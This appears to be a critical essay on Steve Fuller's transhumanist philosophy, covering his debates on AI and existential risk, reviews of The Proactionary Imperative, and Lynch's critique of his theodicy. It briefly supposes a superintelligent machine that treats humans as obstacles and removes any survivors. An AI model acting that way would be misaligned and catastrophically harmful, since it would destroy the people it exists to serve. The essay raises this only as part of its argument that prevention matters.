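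Some of this history is shaky. Paul Baran did design a network at RAND to survive a nuclear attack, but the builders of ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, mainly wanted researchers to share scarce computers. The United States also tried to prevent nuclear war, through deterrence, a hotline to Moscow and arms treaties, as well as preparing for its aftermath. Americans could enjoy the by-products of Cold War research because nuclear war never happened, and planning for the aftermath does little to explain why it didn't.

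The practical advice is better than the history. Fuller borrows a distinction from the archaeologist Peter Bleed. Reliable tools are overdesigned to withstand every stress the maker anticipates, whereas maintainable tools are easy to repair when something unexpected breaks them. Fuller wants society to be more like a maintainable tool. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations, for example, could make the system more reliable with backup servers, but it would also need staff who could draw up a schedule by hand if the AI failed in a way nobody had foreseen. Fuller suggests that social scientists show people disaster scenarios and ask what they could least bear to lose, so that innovation policy can concentrate on preserving or recovering those things. A government could do this for AI now, and it would be worth doing even if Bostrom were wrong.

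All of this, however, assumes that some people survive. In Kahn's scenario, at least half of humanity lives to use the new technologies, but in Bostrom's nobody does. Suppose that over some period there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills half of us and a 1 per cent chance of one that kills us all. Preparation would help in the first disaster, and its by-products would be useful in the 89 per cent of cases where neither happens. In the remaining 1 per cent, only prevention would have helped. Kahn's argument is therefore a good reason to prepare for disasters as well as try to prevent them, but not to replace prevention with preparation.

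Fuller replies that partial loss is much more likely than extinction. That is plausible for nuclear war and climate change, his two main examples. It is less obvious for a machine that treats humans as obstacles to its goal, because it would have the same reason to remove any survivors as it had to remove the others.

Fuller supports his optimism with two borrowed ideas that don't fit a catastrophe. One is "antifragility", Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for the capacity to gain from shocks. Something can gain only from a shock it survives, and Taleb himself joined Read in urging precaution against ruin. The other is the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness", by which countries that industrialise late can do so faster because they learn from those that went first. Fuller thinks humanity after a catastrophe would have the same advantage over humanity before it.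 But Gerschenkron's latecomers could import machines, money and engineers from the countries ahead of them, which survivors of a catastrophe could not do.

### On stage with Rushkoff, Sandberg, Bohan and Yampolskiy

On 11 August 2015, a month before the first IEET essay, Fuller joined a panel on AI at IBM Watson in New York. The transcript is in Virtual Futures' *Virtually Human*. Fuller said there was nothing weird about trying to build minds greater than ours. He argued that modern philosophers from Kant to Bentham had based their theories of science and ethics on agents with much greater cognitive powers than ordinary people, and he saw AI as a response to those ideals.

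He then proposed a criterion for citizenship similar to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. He said that women and ethnic minorities had to fight for citizenship, and that each struggle made people think about belonging more abstractly, with less attention to bodies. He expected machines to raise the same kind of problem and thought society would settle it through judgement calls that eventually won enough agreement.

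Douglas Rushkoff, who moderated, objected that all this was a distraction. He said there was no evidence that a machine would ever experience anything, whereas an algorithm following its instructions could already crash the stock market. Fuller replied that this was "just the problem with capitalism". He agreed that it was serious, but said we would still have to decide whether the machines had agency.

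They were talking about different problems, and both are real. But one weakness in Fuller's analogy with earlier struggles for citizenship is that a machine that passes a conversational test may have no interests at all, particularly if it was trained on human conversation. Women and minorities had the same kinds of interests as the men who excluded them, and everyone had ample evidence of it.

Fuller discussed AI with Anders Sandberg and Elise Bohan at Kings Place in London on 16 February 2023. FUTURES Podcast's *Our Superhuman Future w/ Elise Bohan, Prof. Steve Fuller & Anders Sandberg* bills all three as transhumanists, and nobody on the panel was there to oppose enhancement. The panel can at first look like a continuation of the old dispute because Sandberg and Bohan both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The podcast has released the recording with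 a list of timed topics, but the list doesn't show who held which view, and the transcript is still marked "coming soon".

The timings give some idea of the discussion's priorities. It reached AI's impact on human identity after about fifteen minutes, and the next listed topic, morphological freedom, more than twenty-three minutes later. Existential risks have their own heading near the end, but the next heading, on risk-taking, comes only 34 seconds later.

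Fuller's debate with Roman Yampolskiy, "AI and the mysteries of reality", probably took place at Hay-on-Wye between 23 and 26 May 2025. HowTheLightGetsIn, the Institute of Art and Ideas' festival, lists it among its past debates at Hay. The advance notice mentions the 2024 Nobel Prizes, so the debate was held after October 2024, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the notice in April 2026. The only Hay festival between those dates was in May 2025. Yampolskiy was there that year. HowTheLightGetsIn's *Philosophy Lunch with Roman Yampolskiy* announces a lunch on Saturday 24 May, and CSSC's *'Us and Them' Panel at the HowTheLightGetsIn Hay Festival* (2025) confirms the festival's dates.

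The molecular biologist Güneş Taylor was most likely the host. IAI credits Taylor on the video alongside Fuller, Yampolskiy and the curator Suzanne Livingston, but the notice lists only the other three as debaters, and IAI's profile *Güneş Taylor* describes a regular host. The festival's list has the philosopher Alva Noë in place of Taylor. Noë may have dropped out, since the video credits omit him.

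The debate was about whether AI can make genuine discoveries. Its notice cites the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry as signs of progress, along with start-ups that were trying to build an "AI Scientist". The prizes are weaker evidence than they sound, because in both cases people chose the problem and built the tool for it. The physics prize honoured work that made machine learning possible, and half of the chemistry prize went to the makers of a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

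The notices don't record what anyone argued on the day. Elsewhere, Yampolskiy warns that humanity may be about to lose control of AI, and HowTheLightGetsIn quotes Livingston as saying that AI will require us to "open up our idea of the human". Someone could hold either view and answer yes or no to the question about discovery. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's fears should be more worried if the answer is yes.

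### Unread research

Fuller gave his own answer six months later, on 26 November 2025, in a live episode of FUTURES Podcast recorded at Warwick, *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*. The transcript is machine-made and unedited. Asked whether AI could show us which problems to work on, Fuller said yes. He pointed out that generative AI draws on "our own stuff", and he thinks its answers surprise us partly because we have never properly read or understood what we have written.

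He called this neglected material "undiscovered public knowledge", a phrase the information scientist Don Swanson coined in 1986. Swanson had noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, to thicker blood. The two sets of papers had different readers, and nobody had combined them to suggest fish oil as a treatment.

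Fuller estimated that about 80 per cent of academic publications go more or less uncited or unread. That figure is believable for the humanities but much too high for medicine. He explained that academics crowd towards the research frontier because marginal topics bring no jobs, promotion or funding. AI has no career to protect, so in principle it can search all academic work without prejudice.

This idea is attractive, but "in principle" is the right qualification. A language model learns from text that mentions popular findings far more often than neglected ones, so it can pick up the academics' bias without sharing their motives. Someone would have to direct it to the neglected papers.

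### Fuller's two tests in late 2026

In 2003 Fuller said he would worry more if ordinary people were likely to get superhuman machines, and that machines would have to prove themselves on problems that humans had failed to solve. By late 2026 AI had largely met both conditions.

More than a billion people now use AI, though not all of them have the most capable systems, because a small number of companies decide which models to release and at what price. This is still much closer to Fuller's middle-class users across the globe than to a machine in a government laboratory, so by his own standard he should now take Bostrom's concerns more seriously. Wide access doesn't necessarily make AI safer. Fuller's example of knowledge held by a critical mass of people was terrorism, and a system that helps a billion people with their work may also help a few of them do harm.

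AI has also solved problems that had defeated humans for decades. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), discusses AI solutions to what she calls the two big open problems in optimization. One concerns linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. Mathematicians have had efficient methods since 1979, but the number of steps depended on how many digits the numbers had. OpenAI's AI found an efficient method without that dependence. The AI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

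These results go beyond what Fuller described in 2025. An AI may well have drawn on neglected papers to reach them, but the disproof itself was not already in the published literature. The results also answer the question of the Hay debate, at least for mathematics. Bostrom was right that machines could handle new problems, although companies built them by training them largely on human writing, not by reverse-engineering a brain.

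Fuller meant the second test to help decide whether machines deserve to be treated as knowers, and perhaps as persons. Given the proofs, it is hard to deny that AI can produce new knowledge. But they are not evidence either way on whether it has experiences or interests, which most people would want to know before granting it rights.

The proofs bear on the danger of AI, but only as evidence of capability. Bostrom's argument requires machines that are very capable and also have goals that conflict with ours. The computer program Lean was able to check the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture because the conjecture has an exact statement. Nobody has yet written an equally exact statement of what we would want a superintelligence to do.

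## How critics, reviewers and hosts received the arguments

Evidence of how people received Fuller's arguments comes mainly from hosts who wrote about his visits, reviewers of his books and academics who answered him in journals. They wrote far more about the books than the debates, and none reports an audience vote or names a winner. They are also not a representative sample, since people who found him dull or simply agreed with him had little reason to write.

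### Two hosts

The science journalist John Horgan spent most of a day and night with Fuller when Fuller came to speak at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. In *Steve Fuller and the Value of Intellectual Provocation*, written for Scientific American's blog network, Horgan says Fuller talks fast and loudly and is "deadly earnest one moment and guffawing the next". At lunch in Hoboken, a policeman came over to the professors' noisy table to ask why college cost so much, and he and Fuller were soon discussing capitalism and socialism.

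In his public talk, Fuller proposed relaxing ethical restrictions so that people could volunteer for risky enhancement experiments. He also suggested that if science lengthens our lives, the elderly could relieve overpopulation by leaving Earth in spaceships. Fuller didn't convert Horgan, who guessed that Fuller converts few people. Horgan thought human biology could use a little tweaking, but his own paradise would need social change, above all an end to militarism. He valued Fuller for making him reconsider his beliefs about human destiny, truth and the meaning of life, and concluded that provoking people may be better than converting them.

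Fuller could deserve this praise even if nearly all his claims were wrong. It is reasonable to try to provoke an audience in a talk about human destiny, but people deciding whether to relax the rules on human experiments need to know whether the proposal is right.

In April 2014 Fuller spoke by video to a metaphysics class that the philosopher Robert Frodeman taught with Keith Brown at the University of North Texas. Fuller's written answers to the class appear in Brown, Dwinnel and colleagues' *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* (2014). Six years later Frodeman reviewed Fuller's *Nietzschean Meditations* in *Blank and Pitiless*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He called Fuller the leading philosopher of transhumanism and found his account brilliant at points, but he rejected the project.

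Frodeman's main objection is that transhumanists see human limits only as weaknesses to eliminate. He draws on Martin Heidegger, for whom to be human is to care and to be cared for, and argues that nobody can care for immortals because they take care of themselves. But a person who has stopped ageing can still break a leg or lose a friend, and would then need care. The argument therefore works only against complete invulnerability, not against a longer life.

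He also complains that Fuller ignores the danger that only the rich will get enhancements. That is unfair to Fuller's work as a whole, since the welfare state is central to *The Proactionary Imperative*.

### Reviews of *The Proactionary Imperative*

Several reviewers liked *The Proactionary Imperative* for its concern with fairness. The publisher's page quotes praise from Sociological Imagination for the book's attention to social justice issues that libertarian transhumanists might overlook. In the post *The Terrifying Banality of Humanity 2.0*, the blogger at Utopia or Dystopia had criticized Fuller's earlier book for ending up with "a sort of metaphysical justification for evil and violence". In *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, the same blogger found the new book far more "morally anchored".

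A harsher review, which the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted, points out that today's research rules were a response to abuses of vulnerable people, and that Fuller and Lipinska hardly seem aware of how their plans might sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities. Dylan Evans of the London School of Economics also reviewed the book in 2014, and the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective published his review with an exchange.

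The journal *Sociology* ran a symposium on the book, with pieces by Daniel Chernilo (2016) and Michael Hauskeller (2015). Matthew David, a sociologist at Durham, and Dora Meredith of the Technology Strategy Board, a British innovation agency, contributed *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*. They doubt that caution is holding European research back, since the European Union's funding agenda already stresses removing barriers to innovation. They also note that the book's proposals would let everyone steer research by investing their money or their biology, although people differ greatly in what they know about science. They add that distrust of officials who claim to know best doesn't show that expertise outside the market is worthless.

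David and Meredith also reply to the forecast that "up" and "down" will replace left and right. They point out that the left always had both technocrats and romantics, and that the right had similar divisions. Economic growth has long weakened demands for redistribution without ending them. The old axis would disappear only if technology abolished scarcity, for example with 3D printers that made medicine, food and houses for everybody.

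Even that might not be enough. Fuller himself told the North Texas students that positional goods, whose owners feel less superior as others acquire them, are a serious problem for a society of constant self-improvement. A printer might give everyone a house, but not everyone can have the best view. Similarly, if parents buy enhancements so that their children will outdo their classmates, not every child can come out ahead. People would still have reason to argue about who gets what.

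The book also proposes "hedgenomics", in which people who share a genetic condition pool their resources. Another proposal is to extend intellectual property over the human genome to defend it against private ownership. David and Meredith ask why anyone should call the genome property if it passes straight into the public domain. Free software offers a possible answer, since programmers keep their copyright and use it to stop companies from making improved versions proprietary. But this works only because the programmers don't put the code in the public domain.

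Their remaining objection is to the book's religion. Fuller and Lipinska write as Unitarian Christians and treat becoming godlike as a human calling. David and Meredith reply that Western Christianity offers several other models, including a God who sets the clockwork going and a God whose creation humans must look after. They write, "Given options, none is 'imperative'." This is a good point, because even a reader who accepts that humans resemble God could conclude that humans should be careful stewards.

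### Lynch on God's image and the Dover trial

William Lynch, a historian of science, thinks Fuller's religious beliefs explain his enthusiasm for risk. Lynch's *Social Epistemology Transformed* (2016), which discusses Fuller's book *Knowledge* (2015), describes three stages in Fuller's thinking. At first Fuller argued that somebody had to decide how society should organise inquiry. Later he wanted the public to have more say over what scientists work on. In the third stage he held that God made humans in his own image and that they should complete the creation by remaking nature, including human nature.

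Lynch associates this last stage with *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*. In 2004 a Pennsylvania school board decided that pupils should hear about intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of a designer, and parents sued. Manninen recalls in a review of Fuller's *Science* that Fuller was an expert witness for the defence at the 2005 trial, which the board lost. Fuller's position differs from standard creationism, and Lynch says it has more in common with science fiction than with religious conservatism. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Fuller described himself as possibly anti-Darwinian but not anti-evolutionary.

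Fuller argues that natural selection can't explain science. Physicists have laws for the centre of a black hole, which no animal ever needed to understand to survive, so he thinks we must share something of the mind that designed the universe. Lynch replies that science is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. Cultural evolution, in which ideas and institutions spread or die out, then put those abilities to new uses. Most children can learn to read, for example, though their distant ancestors didn't need reading to survive. The fit between mathematics and the universe remains puzzling, but Lynch is right that Darwinism doesn't make science impossible.

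Lynch's deepest worry is Fuller's use of theodicy, the attempt to show that a good God could have reasons for creating a world with so much suffering. One traditional answer is that the suffering serves a larger plan that humans can't see, and Fuller applies this to human progress. Lynch quotes his claim that "total knowledge will justify all the sacrifices that have preceded it", and objects that such a principle could excuse any amount of misery. Lynch finds it hard to believe that anyone could accept this after the Gulag and the Holocaust.

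The principle changes what failure means in a risky experiment. If a trial kills twenty volunteers, a regulator would normally treat their deaths as a reason to stop or redesign it. In a theodicy, the deaths count as a contribution to later knowledge, however many there are, so no result could count against the programme.

Lynch developed an alternative social epistemology in *Cultural Evolution and Social Epistemology* (2017) and *After the Gold Rush* (2018). It is based on evolution and takes a precautionary and ecological attitude to technology. In the second article he also criticised Francis Remedios and Val Dusek, who had written a book on Fuller's recent work, for failing to offer a systematic critique. Malapi-Nelson (2018), however, thought their book gave readers the overview they needed.

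Lynch's alternative combines an evolutionary account of science with a case for precaution, but neither depends on the other. We can't work out how much risk to take from how science evolved, and a convinced Darwinian could be reckless. Lynch argues for precaution out of concern for the people who would suffer, and a believer could share that concern.

### Fuller's answer

Fuller can be rude to critics of his books on intelligent design. After the philosopher A. C. Grayling reviewed one of them, Fuller wrote in New Humanist that Grayling "does not know what he is talking about" and accused him of failing to read the book properly. But he was gracious to Lynch. In *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference* (2016), he accepts Lynch's account of his career and sets out to defend theodicy.

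Fuller grants that a God who tolerates suffering for some ultimate good "may be quite rational and efficient but not very compassionate". He thinks Darwin, who had lost a daughter, rejected such a God largely on moral grounds. Fuller disagrees with Darwin. Following what he sees as the logic of Calvinism, he says compassion is valuable only as a means, and can do harm if it makes people feel safe when they are in danger. In his view, it should lead sufferers to understand rationally that their plight serves a higher purpose.

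Fuller then redescribes evil as error. We can try to prevent errors, or we can let them happen and use them. When we learn, we let errors happen and use them, then try to prevent them. He therefore treats humanity's progress as what the philosopher Karl Popper called a bold hypothesis, which we test by exposing our species to ever greater risk. The longer we beat the odds, Fuller says, the more likely it is that we know what we are doing.

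Popper's idea supports Fuller's argument less than Fuller thinks. Popper admired bold hypotheses because a theory that fails a test can die in our place, but if the hypothesis is the human species, nobody is left to learn from its refutation.

The God of traditional theodicy knows that the good will come, and in many versions can make it up to the victims after death. A research director has neither that knowledge nor that power, so even if God is justified in permitting suffering, it doesn't follow that humans are justified in causing it.

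Fuller's own use of Immanuel Kant supports the same conclusion. In his reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan, universal love means recognising in a disadvantaged person "a rational will like one's own". If the person has a rational will, the experimenter ought to ask for her agreement first, rather than tell her afterwards that her suffering served a purpose.

### The case without the theology

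An atheist can accept much of Fuller's argument for risk, including his points that delay leads to deaths and that some knowledge comes only from trying things. Lynch himself notes that Fuller admits the assumption that God exists may be merely useful, because it motivates us to transform the world.

The theology adds a reason to accept harm to people who didn't volunteer. Fuller offered the North Texas class a secular substitute. He said we learn from science and technology that "those who dare, win", although the winners may be other people we identify with, perhaps in a later generation.

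Like his praise of self-sacrifice, this suits volunteers but not people whom others put at risk. Frodeman doubts that the workers of the industrial revolution would have agreed to be martyrs for the pleasure of future generations. We may be glad of the railways and still think the mill owners treated their workers badly. Without theodicy, Fuller can defend a more adventurous society of volunteers, but he can't dismiss the objections of people who never agreed to take part.

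### The intellectual as provocateur

In November 2025 Fuller told FUTURES Podcast that to communicate thinking, you have to induce it in others. He said academics tend to bludgeon their listeners with knowledge until they give in. He prefers aphorisms, which, like good poems, can have several meanings, even contradictory ones. He writes most of his tweets while working on something else, and described them as notes, "almost like froth".

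He also thinks academics become intellectuals only when they address the public. Lecturers don't have to persuade students, he argues, because students need marks, but a public audience is free to disagree. He thinks intellectuals get into trouble because people understand them all too well, and he regards it as progress when you can "insult people and people recognize they're being insulted".

The philosopher David Roden objected to Fuller's insulting portrayal of transhumanism's opponents as zombies. In *Politics as Zombie Warfare* (2015), he replied that a humanist who won't engage with others as rational beings betrays humanism.

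Fuller expects intellectuals to change their own minds too, and to do it in public. His model is the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who moved from the far left towards the neoconservatives as he thought and talked about events. Fuller says a podcaster with integrity would one day listen to himself, dislike what he heard and change his views, even if it meant losing a hundred thousand followers.

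Fuller may therefore be experimenting when he makes a claim on stage, so it is worth checking whether he has defended it in print against objections. He has clearly done so for the proactionary principle, but not for his suggestion that elderly people emigrate into space. He has made that suggestion more than once, and it is hard to tell how seriously he means it.

Criticism of the claims Fuller makes on stage can still be fair. In his reply to Lynch, he attacked academics who use "studied ambivalence" to avoid responsibility for what they say, and endorsed Jean-Paul Sartre's view that we are responsible for what we say and what we leave unsaid. By that standard, his critics may take his call for riskier experiments on humans literally until he withdraws it.
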